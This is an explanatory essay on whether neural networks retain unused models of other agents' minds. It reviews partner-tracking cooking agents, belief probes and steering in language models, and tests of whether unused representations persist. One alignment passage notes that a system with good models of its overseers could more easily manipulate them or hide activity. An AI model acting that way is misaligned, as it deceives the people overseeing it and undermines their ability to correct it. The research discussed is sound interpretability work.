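# Do trained neural networks keep models of other minds that they do not use?

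## The question and the background it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic process that sets them. Some networks train on text that people wrote, and others train in simulated worlds that contain other agents. Either kind can come to carry information about what someone else believes, wants or can do, which amounts to a model of another mind. The corresponding human capacity is called theory of mind, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) defines as the ability to reason about the mental states of others. A network may need such a model during one part of its training but not the next, and few experiments have examined what happens to the model once it is no longer needed.

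### A cook that learns its partners' strengths

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks share one score for the soups they deliver. The cooks have to put ingredients in the pot and serve the soup. Partners differed in how fast they were at each of these tasks, pausing for between one and nine time steps between actions. The agent could not directly observe these speeds, but it could decide which task its partner worked on. It was rewarded only for progress on soups, not for estimating its partner's speed.

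The agent came to track its partners' speeds anyway. Its memory is a list of 128 numbers that it updates at every time step. The researchers ran trained agents with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, 20 times each, and checked whether a simple classifier could predict a partner's speed from these numbers. At the start of an episode, the classifier did no better than one trained on random numbers, but its accuracy rose as the agent spent time with the partner. It rose most for agents that had trained with many partners and could direct them, less for agents that had trained with only one, and least for agents that had trained with many but could not direct them. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths. The agent's memory shifted accordingly, and the agent reassigned the work.

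Knowing how fast a partner serves soup is a modest kind of knowledge about its mind, because speed is a competence rather than a belief or desire. But it is still a property of the partner, and the agent has to infer it from behaviour.

Mon-Williams and colleagues did not test what happens if the same agent then trains for a long time in kitchens where it cooks alone. Making soup would no longer depend on judging a partner. Would the ability to track partners remain in the agent's weights?

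That question sits between two others, and an answer to any one of the three leaves the rest open.

- Does a model of another mind form without use? To find out, one would train a cook beside partners whose speed makes no difference to the score, then look for the speed in its memory.
- Does it survive disuse? Here the subject is the cook that learned to track partners and then worked alone. One would stop all further training, bring a partner back and look again. Stopping the training matters, since otherwise the agent might simply relearn the skill during the test.
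- Can it be revived? If the ability seems to have gone, one would resume training with partners and count the steps until it returns, against the count for a cook that starts from nothing. A large saving would mean that something had remained which the earlier test failed to pick up.

Much of the relevant evidence comes from networks that keep or lose other kinds of information, such as skill at an earlier task. Applying those results to models of other minds requires a separate argument.

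### Weights and activity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, or "neurons", with a weight on each connection that sets its strength. A neuron typically multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights are fixed once training ends. The neurons' outputs make up the network's activity, which changes with every input. A representation is a pattern in the activity that carries information about something.

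In the kitchen, the agent's activity holds what it has worked out about today's partner, and its weights hold the procedure for working it out. The information about the partner is absent at the first time step and builds up during the episode. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built agents around this division, with a learning procedure in the weights and the state of that procedure on the current task in the activity. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reported that a network trained in this way can keep learning within a task while its weights stay constant.

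Examining the cook's memory while it works alone therefore can't show whether it has a procedure for estimating a partner's speed. The memory would contain no estimate, because there is no partner, but the procedure might still be intact. In the same way, watching someone read an English newspaper doesn't show whether she knows Portuguese. Testing for the procedure requires an input that would trigger it.

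### Loss, gradient descent and reward

Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing on its training data. The standard method is gradient descent. For every weight it computes a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone were slightly larger. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an essay comparing the method with natural selection, points out that in a large language model this calculation covers billions or trillions of weights for each new batch of text. Each weight then moves a little way downhill:

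new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that scales the step. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.02. In this plain form, the change in a weight depends only on the slope and the learning rate. The rule has no term for keeping or discarding whole capacities, so a capacity changes only when the weights that produce it change.

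A loss is easy to define when the right answer is known. In the kitchen, nobody can say which action was correct at a given step. The agents therefore learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards when the work goes well, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to better results. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights, but the loss is computed from the rewards.

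### How language models train

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Much text is about people who are mistaken, who want things or who hide them. When a woman in a story goes to fetch her keys, a network that has kept track of where she thinks they are has a better chance of predicting the next word.

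Post-training is shorter than pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. It may continue with selected examples of good answers or switch to reinforcement learning. Some reinforcement learning rewards outputs that human raters prefer, and some rewards answers that pass an automatic check, as in mathematics and programming. A model trained on raters' preferences plausibly still has a use for what it learned about people. A model trained on automatically checked problems may have less use for it, though the essay *Thoughts on Human Models* observes that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them.

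### Reading a network with a probe

The classifier in the kitchen study was a linear probe, a tool that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced. A researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the fact of interest is already known, records the activity each time, and fits a small classifier to predict the fact from the activity:

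p = softmax(Wh + b)

The list h holds the recorded activity. W and b are the probe's own adjustable numbers, which turn h into one score for each possible answer, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Take a memory of only two numbers and the possible answers "fast" and "slow". Let the fitted score for "fast" be 2h₁ − h₂, and let the score for "slow" be zero throughout. Two episodes might then read as follows:

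- h = (1.5, 0.5) gives "fast" a score of 2.5, hence a probability of 0.92.
- h = (0.2, 1.4) gives "fast" a score of −1.0, hence a probability of 0.27.

Fitting a probe does not change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. Probes are judged by how they perform on runs that were not used to fit them. For each partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues fitted their probes on 16 of the 20 runs and tested them on the other four.

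Researchers can also use probes to look for beliefs in language models. They usually use the false-belief task from developmental psychology, in which someone leaves an object in one place, another person moves it while the owner is away, and the test-taker must say where the owner will look. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied probes to two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, as they processed such stories. Probes on some attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, could recover both what was true in the story and what the character believed. The truth was generally easier to recover.

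A probe's success is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because some of the information in a network's input can be read from its later layers even without training. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it was trained, and layers with random weights still cut the probes' error rate from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. The kitchen study's baseline does not address this, because it is a probe fitted to random numbers, which contain no information about the partner. An untrained network that observed the partner would have been a harder comparison. Comparing the three groups of agents partly makes up for the lack of one, since all of them met the same 46 partners during testing and the differences in what their memories held must therefore come from how they had trained.

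Low probe accuracy can also mislead. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The information was already in the network, but the earlier probes had not used the labels that revealed it. A probe that fails on the cook after its long period of solo training could be failing for the same reason. It could also be failing because the pattern has moved, if the researcher fitted the probe before the solo training and did not refit it afterwards.

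A probe also doesn't show that the network uses what it represents. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the claim that a representation has formed with the claim that later computation uses it. Showing use requires an intervention, which means changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that pushing the models' activity along the directions found by the belief probes changed the models' answers, including answers on tasks for which nobody had fitted the probe. It also reports that irrelevant changes of wording shifted the representation of the character's belief but not the representation of the true state of affairs. The kitchen study includes no such intervention. Its evidence for use is behavioural, in that the agents gave partners more of the work those partners were fast at.

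### Why the answer matters for alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want, have reasons to hope for either answer. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that an AI system can manipulate its overseers or hide activity from them much more easily if it has a good psychological model of them, and so calls for more work on AI that does without human models. Keller and Eisenmann note that to plant a false belief on purpose, an agent has to grasp that others can hold one. But a system also needs a model of people to work out what they are asking for, which is why *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use". Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, examines the role of theory of mind in specifying goals and in empathy, and the opportunities and risks of each. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved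 Species* points out, however, that a system can predict how friends behave without being friendly. If models of people outlast training that has no use for them, a system recently trained only on program code could still have the means to manipulate or help people, and its work on code might reveal neither.

A common argument from evolution is that a network will lose its model of other minds once nothing in training depends on it. When a capacity stops helping organisms survive or reproduce, their descendants tend to lose it, and training, like natural selection, preserves what improves results.

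## What counts as a model of another agent's mind

To check whether training erases a network's model of other minds, we first need a way to tell that the network had one. Accurate predictions of what another agent will do are not enough to show this. If a colleague is usually right about where her keys are, a network that represents only where the keys are will usually predict correctly where she looks.

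### A definition with three tests

For present purposes, a representation of what another agent believes, wants or can do counts as a model of its mind if it passes three tests:

- False-belief test: where the agent's belief differs from the facts, the representation follows the belief.
- Transfer test: the representation works for agents and settings that the network has not met before.
- Intervention test: changing the representation changes what the network predicts the agent will do.

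One classic false-belief task uses a box with a candy label and a pencil inside. An observer who has seen the pencil must predict what a friend, who has seen only the label, will guess. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) writes this task as a short program. To predict that the friend will guess candy, the program needs one variable for what the observer believes is in the box and another for what the observer thinks the friend believes. A simpler version of the programming language lacks the second kind of variable, so a program written in it has to use the observer's own belief as the friend's and wrongly predicts "pencil". A network that represents only the state of the world would make the same mistake.

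Abilities and desires can't be false, so they need a looser version of the false-belief test. The representation has to track the particular agent's abilities or desires in cases where that agent differs from the average agent or from the network's own situation.

The intervention test allows for a model of a mind that the network isn't currently using, because the test applies when the network has to predict someone. A cook that has worked alone for a million steps can still pass when a partner comes back. A representation that never affects any prediction can't pass.

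### Four hard cases

A program that plays rock-paper-scissors against one opponent might keep a table showing that she plays rock 60 per cent of the time after a loss and 20 per cent after a win. Editing the table changes the program's predictions, so the table passes the intervention test. It fails the other two tests, so it counts as a record of her behaviour rather than a model of her mind. It doesn't help predict a new opponent, and it gives the wrong probability when she loses a round but thinks she won, because its entries depend on what happened and not on what she thinks happened.

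The Overcooked agent's estimate of its partner's speed is a better candidate for a model of another agent's mind, because the agent forms a new estimate for each partner. But the estimate is not evidence that the agent could cope with a partner who is mistaken about where the onions are.

None of the tests requires the other agent to be real, so a model of a fictional character's mind can count. What a character does next depends on what she thinks, just as it would for a real person. Unlike life, though, a story can state a belief outright. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) therefore distinguishes asserted beliefs ("Anna believes the cup is blue") from derived ones, which the reader has to work out from what the character saw. Derived beliefs are better evidence of a model of the character's mind, because repeating an asserted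 belief is much easier than deriving one.

The last case is a chatbot's representation of its user. A network that represents her age and gender has only a profile of her, because these are not states of her mind. But suppose she wrongly believes that her program sorts a list. A network would have a model of her mind in the full sense if it represented both her belief and the program's real behaviour, and used her belief to predict how she will read an error message.

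### Probes for a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained the belief probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B described earlier. They used stories from BigToM, a collection of short false-belief problems. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher's contents to the end of the story and recorded the activity of every attention head at the last token. They then fitted one probe for whether the statement was true and another for whether Noor would think it was true.

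| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noor sees the swap | true, and Noor agrees | false, and Noor disagrees |
| Noor misses the swap | true, but Noor disagrees | false, but Noor agrees |

In Mistral, the best head for the truth reached 97.8 per cent accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The best head for the protagonist's belief reached 78.3 per cent, and most heads did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A belief probe that actually tracked the truth would get nearly every story right when the protagonist saw the change and nearly every story wrong when she missed it. The best belief head scored 80.7 and 76.2 per cent on these two kinds of story, so it was tracking something other than the truth.

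Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models used this information by pushing the activity of selected heads in a chosen direction while the models answered questions about the protagonist's beliefs. The direction that worked pointed towards "the protagonist believes this and it is false", and came from a third probe fitted to all four combinations in the table at once.

| Questions about beliefs | Mistral, before → after | DeepSeek, before → after |
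| --- | --- | --- |
| Protagonist missed the change | 33% → 66% | 47% → 74% |
| Protagonist saw the change | 95% → 85% | 73% → 63% |
| Both versions of a story correct | 31% → 58% | 37% → 38% |

The bottom row matters most. Mistral's gain is more convincing than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek improved on false beliefs but hardly improved at answering both versions of the same story correctly, so the push seems mostly to have made it favour the outdated belief, whether or not the protagonist still held it.

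Random pushes had almost no effect on Mistral, and neither did pushes along the direction from the protagonist probe alone, perhaps because the signal for the truth overwhelmed their effect. Directions that are good for reading a concept can differ from those that are good for steering it, so this failure doesn't show that the information was unused. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which studied truthfulness and sentiment, found a direction that barely separated the two classes but still changed the model's behaviour.

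Those questions were about beliefs, while the intervention test concerns what the agent will do. The researchers applied the direction they had found with belief questions, unchanged, to questions about the protagonist's next action. Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief versions rose from 30 to 40 per cent. On ToMi, a benchmark with quite different stories, the same direction raised false-belief accuracy from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent. These effects are modest, but they count towards both the transfer test and the intervention test. Models can also be much less accurate about actions than about beliefs. In the same comparison, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 69 per cent of the false-belief questions about beliefs but only 19 per cent of those about actions.

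This is an early result on two small models. Without intervention, one of them, Mistral, did worse than chance on false beliefs, while GPT-4 was right 98 per cent of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to models that process video. Its videos show two agents in a simple grid of three rooms, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. Probes on many attention heads could distinguish what the protagonist had perceived from what an all-seeing observer would know, and shifting the most informative heads improved the models' answers.

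### How a language model looks up a belief

Probes can show that a belief is readable without showing how the network arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person could not have seen it filled.

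The network relies on an operation that the researchers call a lookback. It copies one label to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside a piece of information early in the text. The other copy, the pointer, travels to a later token. When the later token needs the information, an attention head matches pointer to address and brings the information forward. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are as follows:

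1. The network labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink. The character and object labels are present at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activity at the word "coffee" holds the labels for Carla and the cup, together with the label "second drink".
3. The names in the question bring pointers for Carla and the cup to the final token. The network matches them to the addresses stored at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink". The word itself has not arrived yet.
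4. Between layers 52 and 56, the final token uses "second drink" as a new pointer and fetches "coffee".

The best evidence for this account comes from copying activity between runs on two stories. The researchers ran the network on a second story that told the events in the opposite order and used new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea" and tea came first. They then copied the activity at the final token from this run into the run on the original story. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the network answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the word had already arrived. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the network answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. It did so because the copied activity carried the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

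Some versions of the story add that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The network makes another label for that sentence and, between layers 24 and 31, uses it to give Bob access to information about what Carla did. This information is probably Carla's own order label, although Prakash and colleagues note that they can't determine this from stories with only two characters.

In these stories people lack information, but nobody holds a wrong belief about a container. A story that Steele and colleagues used does involve one. Anna paints a cup blue, and then Ben paints it red. Carol watches Anna but not Ben. The cup is red and Carol thinks it is blue. If the lookback mechanism carries over, the network would get there as follows:

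1. "Blue" is stored with the labels for Anna, the cup and "first colour". "Red" is stored with those for Ben, the cup and "second colour".
2. The sentence about what Carol saw connects her to Anna's label and leaves Ben's out.
3. When the question about Carol arrives, the network goes from Carol to Anna, and from Anna and the cup to "first colour".
4. "First colour" leads to "blue".

Nobody has traced all four steps on this story, but Prakash and colleagues report that their mechanism also appears on BigToM, which contains genuine false beliefs. Steele and colleagues confirmed that Qwen2.5-7B's answer depends on what the observer saw. When they changed which painter the observer watches, the answer switched to the other colour in 99 per cent of cases.

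The account doesn't explain where the network separates the blue Carol believes in from the real red. Steele and colleagues used texts that state both a character's belief and the true colour, and looked for parts of the network's activity that controlled its answers. One part, which they call the value slot, holds a colour. They located it using questions about the belief and, separately, questions about reality. In both cases, changing the slot altered answers to the other kind of question almost as strongly, so the slot doesn't mark whose colour it holds. A second component, a router, acts at the question and selects either the believed colour or the true one. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on questions about the belief fell from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

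The false-belief test therefore has to cover every step from story to answer. A researcher who intervened only on the value slot would conclude that the model doesn't distinguish belief from reality, though its answers plainly do. The experiment also doesn't address part of the intervention test, because every answer was a colour and no question was about what a character would do.

### Belief or wording?

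Even if all these numbers are right, they may have little to do with minds, because the probes and the models may be responding to the wording of the stories. In Noor's case no single word determines the answer, since "almond" goes with agreement in one row of the first table and disagreement in the other. But a simple rule is enough to get the answer right: choose the earlier contents if the story contains "does not see", and the later ones otherwise. The rule would fail if a customer told Noor about the swap.

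Behavioural studies partly support the sceptic. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier work found language models respond to changes in what a character believes, but less reliably than people do, and that small changes to the stories break the effect. Researchers also disagree about whether the false-belief task measures the same thing in language models as in people.

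Steele and colleagues built their texts to block the cheapest shortcuts:

- They randomised the order of the clauses, so that repeating the last colour mentioned would not work. Qwen2.5-3B scored a respectable 87 per cent on stories like Carol's, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. The 7B models they tested solved the task in either order.
- They put two colours in each false-belief item, so that a model could not pass by copying the only one available. The importance of this is clear from a 3B model that scored 94 per cent on nested beliefs (what one character thinks another believes) when the text contained one colour, and 28 per cent when it contained two.
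- They changed the verb. A router found with "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", though they checked this in only one model.

These controls rule out recency, copying and dependence on one verb. A rule tied to phrases about who sees whom could still explain the results, since all the derived beliefs in the study depend on such phrases. The researchers consider the small number of templates a limitation.

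Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general remedy, which is to measure how much the wording gives away. One trains a simple classifier on the text alone, for example on counts of short sequences of words or letters, and treats its score as a floor. The probe gets credit only for what it adds:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and Garg sets it to 1 where it is unknown. For example, published probes for whether a statement is true were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The text classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance, so wording can't explain the probes' score of 0.97. With the ceiling set to 1, the probes recovered 0.48 of the possible 0.51 above the classifier's score, or 94 per cent.

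Probes for attributes of the user provide much weaker evidence. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier given only the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-play written to reveal the attribute, so although the model may well represent its users, these scores are no evidence either way. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compressed the activity of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters into a "user vector", from which probes could read 13 attributes almost as well as from the full activity. This shows that little was lost in compression, but not how much about the 13 attributes could have been read from the user's words.

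In a harder test, Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. This leaves some room for a probe to score higher and show that the model has inferred more about the user than her wording reveals.

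## What it means for a representation to be unused

Someone who says that a network doesn't use its model of another mind could mean any of four things. The cook from the kitchen study can illustrate them all.

| Sense | Example | What would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never useful | The cook has only ever trained beside partners whose speed made no difference to the score. | Knowing what the training rewarded |
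| Formerly useful | The cook learned to direct its partners and has since trained alone. | Knowing what both stages of training rewarded |
| Idle | The cook still trains with partners but happens to be alone in this episode. | Comparing this episode with one that includes a partner |
| Inert | A probe can read the partner's speed from the cook's memory, but changing that part of the memory never changes what the cook does. | Intervening in situations where the speed ought to matter |

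"Never useful" and "formerly useful" describe a training history, "idle" describes the current input, and "inert" describes the connection between the representation and the output. A representation can therefore fit more than one description, and fitting one doesn't guarantee that it fits another. For example, a representation of a partner's speed is never useful if that speed makes no difference to the score, but it isn't inert if it still affects which of two equally good actions the cook chooses.

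### How claims of persistence go wrong

A representation persists if the loss once depended on it and it survives training in which the loss no longer does. Suppose a laboratory has a language model that tracks what characters in stories believe. It trains the model for a long time on programming problems and then asks whether the belief tracking survived. The laboratory could get this wrong in at least four ways.

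- The researchers probe the model while it writes code, find no beliefs and conclude that the capacity has gone, when it may only be idle.
- They give the model a false-belief story, find the belief, and conclude that training preserves what it doesn't need. But perhaps one programming problem in fifty described a confused user. The capacity would then have been idle on most inputs and useful on a few, and those few could have kept it in working order.
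- They ask what the character will do, get a wrong answer, and conclude that training erased the capacity. The network may still represent the belief, with the representation now inert.
- They find the belief and credit the original training. A network that never had any use for beliefs might have yielded the same probe score.

The last mistake is the hardest to notice because the evidence looks direct. To avoid it, researchers need a second network for which the information was never useful.

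### Tense in sentences that are all in the past

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built such comparison networks for grammatical properties. They trained sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, on natural language inference. This task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

The researchers took a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help an encoder trained on these pairs choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other encoders on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection, where tense varied. They then froze all the encoders and fitted probes to tell past from present in new sentences. The probes were tested on different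 verbs from those used to fit them, so they could not succeed by memorising verbs.

One of the encoders was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. This version averaged its activity over all the words. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the probing task.

| Starting point for the word embeddings | Probe accuracy, tense fixed in training | Probe accuracy, tense varied in training |
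| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Random | 63.1% | 63.8% |

In the top row, removing every reason to represent tense barely changed how well a probe could read it. Results were similar for the number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject or object, and for three other encoder designs. With pretrained embeddings, holding the property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points.

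So a property can be readable even if the task doesn't require it. Given the 82.8 per cent next to it, the score of 82.9 per cent is not grounds for concluding that the encoder judges implication partly by tense. Nor do the two scores show that tense was unused. Ravichander and colleagues established that tense was no help in the past-tense task, but in this experiment they did not alter the tense information inside an encoder to see whether its answers changed.

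Most of the tense information the probe could read came from the pretrained word embeddings, as the drop from the top row to the bottom one shows. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for words at a network's input. The pretrained ones came from earlier training on a large body of text, in which "walks" and "walked" appear near different words. For the averaging BiLSTM trained on the full collection, using random embeddings instead lowered probe accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, removing about two-thirds of its margin over guessing. A probe can't distinguish information that came with the embeddings from information the network learned in its latest training.

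The experiment is also a small test of whether an unused representation persists. Information about tense was useful when the embeddings formed and survived training on the past-tense task, which didn't need it, even though that training could have changed the embeddings. But the test was a gentle one, because the training pairs contained hardly any present-tense main verbs, so gradient descent had little occasion to alter the embeddings of those verbs. A few probably did appear, since the researchers' automatic sorting agreed with the probing labels on only 89 per cent of sentences. The test would be harder for a capacity that shares its weights with whatever the new task is teaching.

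### A letter that carries no information

A property can be useless because it is fixed or because it varies at random, as a partner's speed would in a kitchen where speed doesn't matter. Ravichander and colleagues studied the random case with a made-up task. The network received two strings of letters and had to output whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer.

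The network solved the task perfectly. A probe could also tell with 90.3 per cent accuracy whether a string contained a "c", which was irrelevant to the task. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 50.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers varied the size of the network between 10 and 600 units, accuracy on the task stayed the same, but smaller networks held less information about the "c". Spare capacity seems to be part of why networks keep irrelevant information.

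This is evidence that a network can carry information that was never useful, but it is weaker evidence that training put it there. The baseline is guessing rather than an untrained network, and layers with random weights can pass on much of their input, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. Detecting a "c" is also far easier than working out a belief. The letter is already in the input, so a network only has to keep it, whereas someone's false belief has to be derived from what that person saw and missed. It is less obvious that a network would derive a belief that didn't help with its task. Even simple irrelevant features don't always survive, since networks trained on images sometimes suppress them.

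These networks are also old. BiLSTMs were already giving way to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work. Ordinary pretraining text varies in tense and nearly everything else, so repeating the whole experiment on a large language model would require filtering the text and pretraining from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. Training an existing model further on past-tense pairs would take much less, but it would repeat only the half of the experiment in which the network starts with inherited information. Research on transformers does offer a different kind of evidence, from experiments that change a representation and measure how the output changes.

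### Establishing use by intervention

In an intervention, or causal test, the researcher can either remove the information in a representation or replace it with something else.

The Othello network described earlier, a transformer trained to predict legal moves, gives a clean case of replacement. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, researchers then did the following:

1. They ran the network on a sequence of moves and read off the board.
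2. They chose a change to the board, such as flipping one piece from "mine" to "yours".
3. They altered the activity so that it encoded the changed board.
4. They let the network finish its computation and checked which moves it predicted.

The network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, even though the moves it had read led to the original one. If the network had not used its board representation, its predictions would have stayed the same. A similar test looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, writes rhyming couplets. Before the model wrote the second line, its activity represented candidate rhyme words. Suppressing the planned word or injecting a different one changed the second line.

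Information is hard to remove from a network. Ravichander and colleagues tried to make their letter-matching network discard the "c" by training it to defeat an attached classifier that tried to detect the letter. That classifier never did better than guessing. But a new classifier fitted to the same network's activity detected the "c" between 94.5 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on how strongly the training had pushed for removal. The information was still there, in a form the first classifier could not detect. A researcher who relied on the first classifier would have thought the information was gone, and would have taken the network's perfect score on the task as proof that it did not need the information. The network does not need it for this artificial task, but the experiment would not have shown that.

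If researchers completely remove the information and the network does its task as well as before, the network didn't need it for that task. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the information mattered, because the removal may have damaged something else encoded in the same activity.

Replacing a network's activity can put it into a state that no real input would produce if the change is large, so an effect shows that the output can depend on this activity, not that it normally does. Finding no effect doesn't show that the representation is unused, because the experiment may have tested the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues found that the direction from their protagonist probe barely changed Mistral's answers. If they had tried only that direction, the character's belief would have seemed unused.

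The result can also depend on the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found a small part of a language model's activity that holds a few dozen concepts at a time. Removing it left parsing and fluent writing largely intact but impaired flexible inference. A test of fluency alone would have suggested that this part was unused. The damage was also much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could read intermediate steps from its own text. A representation can therefore be called inert only in the situations tested, and tests of a model of other minds have to include situations in which another person's beliefs matter.

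### Answering questions about a belief and acting on it

Language models often state correctly what someone believes and then behave as if they had no idea. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another agent literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent functional theory of mind. They measure the functional kind by regret:

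regret per round = reward from the best reply − reward actually obtained

In their simplest experiment, Llama-2 70B played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move 100 times in a row. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player that chose at random would have a regret of about 1. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's moves with 96.8 per cent accuracy, yet its regret was 0.971. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have reduced it to 0.048.

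The models in that experiment are now several generations old. The researchers asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts and did not look inside the networks, so we can't tell whether Llama-2 represented the opponent's next move while choosing its own. If it did and ignored that representation, the representation was inert in this setting. If it formed a prediction only when asked, the capacity was idle.

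The gap also appears in newer models. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with one question about what the person is aware of, one about what she will do next, and one about whether her behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each.

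| Model | Is Mary aware of the mould? | Will she pay or report it? | Was paying reasonable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15 per cent is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o is making a consistent mistake. It faults Mary for buying mouldy chips, as if she knew they were mouldy.

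Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer to the awareness question back into the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on what people would do rose from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0 to 96.9. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed little for either model. The reminder states Mary's ignorance in words and flags it as relevant, so it could help a network that had never worked out her ignorance while predicting her behaviour, and could equally help one that had worked it out but not used it in the prediction. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was present and unused during the original prediction.

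Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, addressed this ambiguity using three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4 per cent of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions, and a reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. (Gu and colleagues report 88.1 and 38.5 per cent for the same model, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how one runs the test.) Adding a brief round of training on an answered question from the same family of scenarios raised the behaviour score further, to 69.7 per cent.

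Quick recovery of this kind looks like the revival of dormant knowledge. Saxena and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove the network already held all the knowledge it needed, and they are right, because the help itself supplies information. Help also isn't always enough. On a harder benchmark about how people's mental states change over time, they gave the models a table of the correct mental states. Qwen2.5-7B still answered only 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and the other two models did far worse. Those failures can't come only from a missing belief, because the prompt included it.

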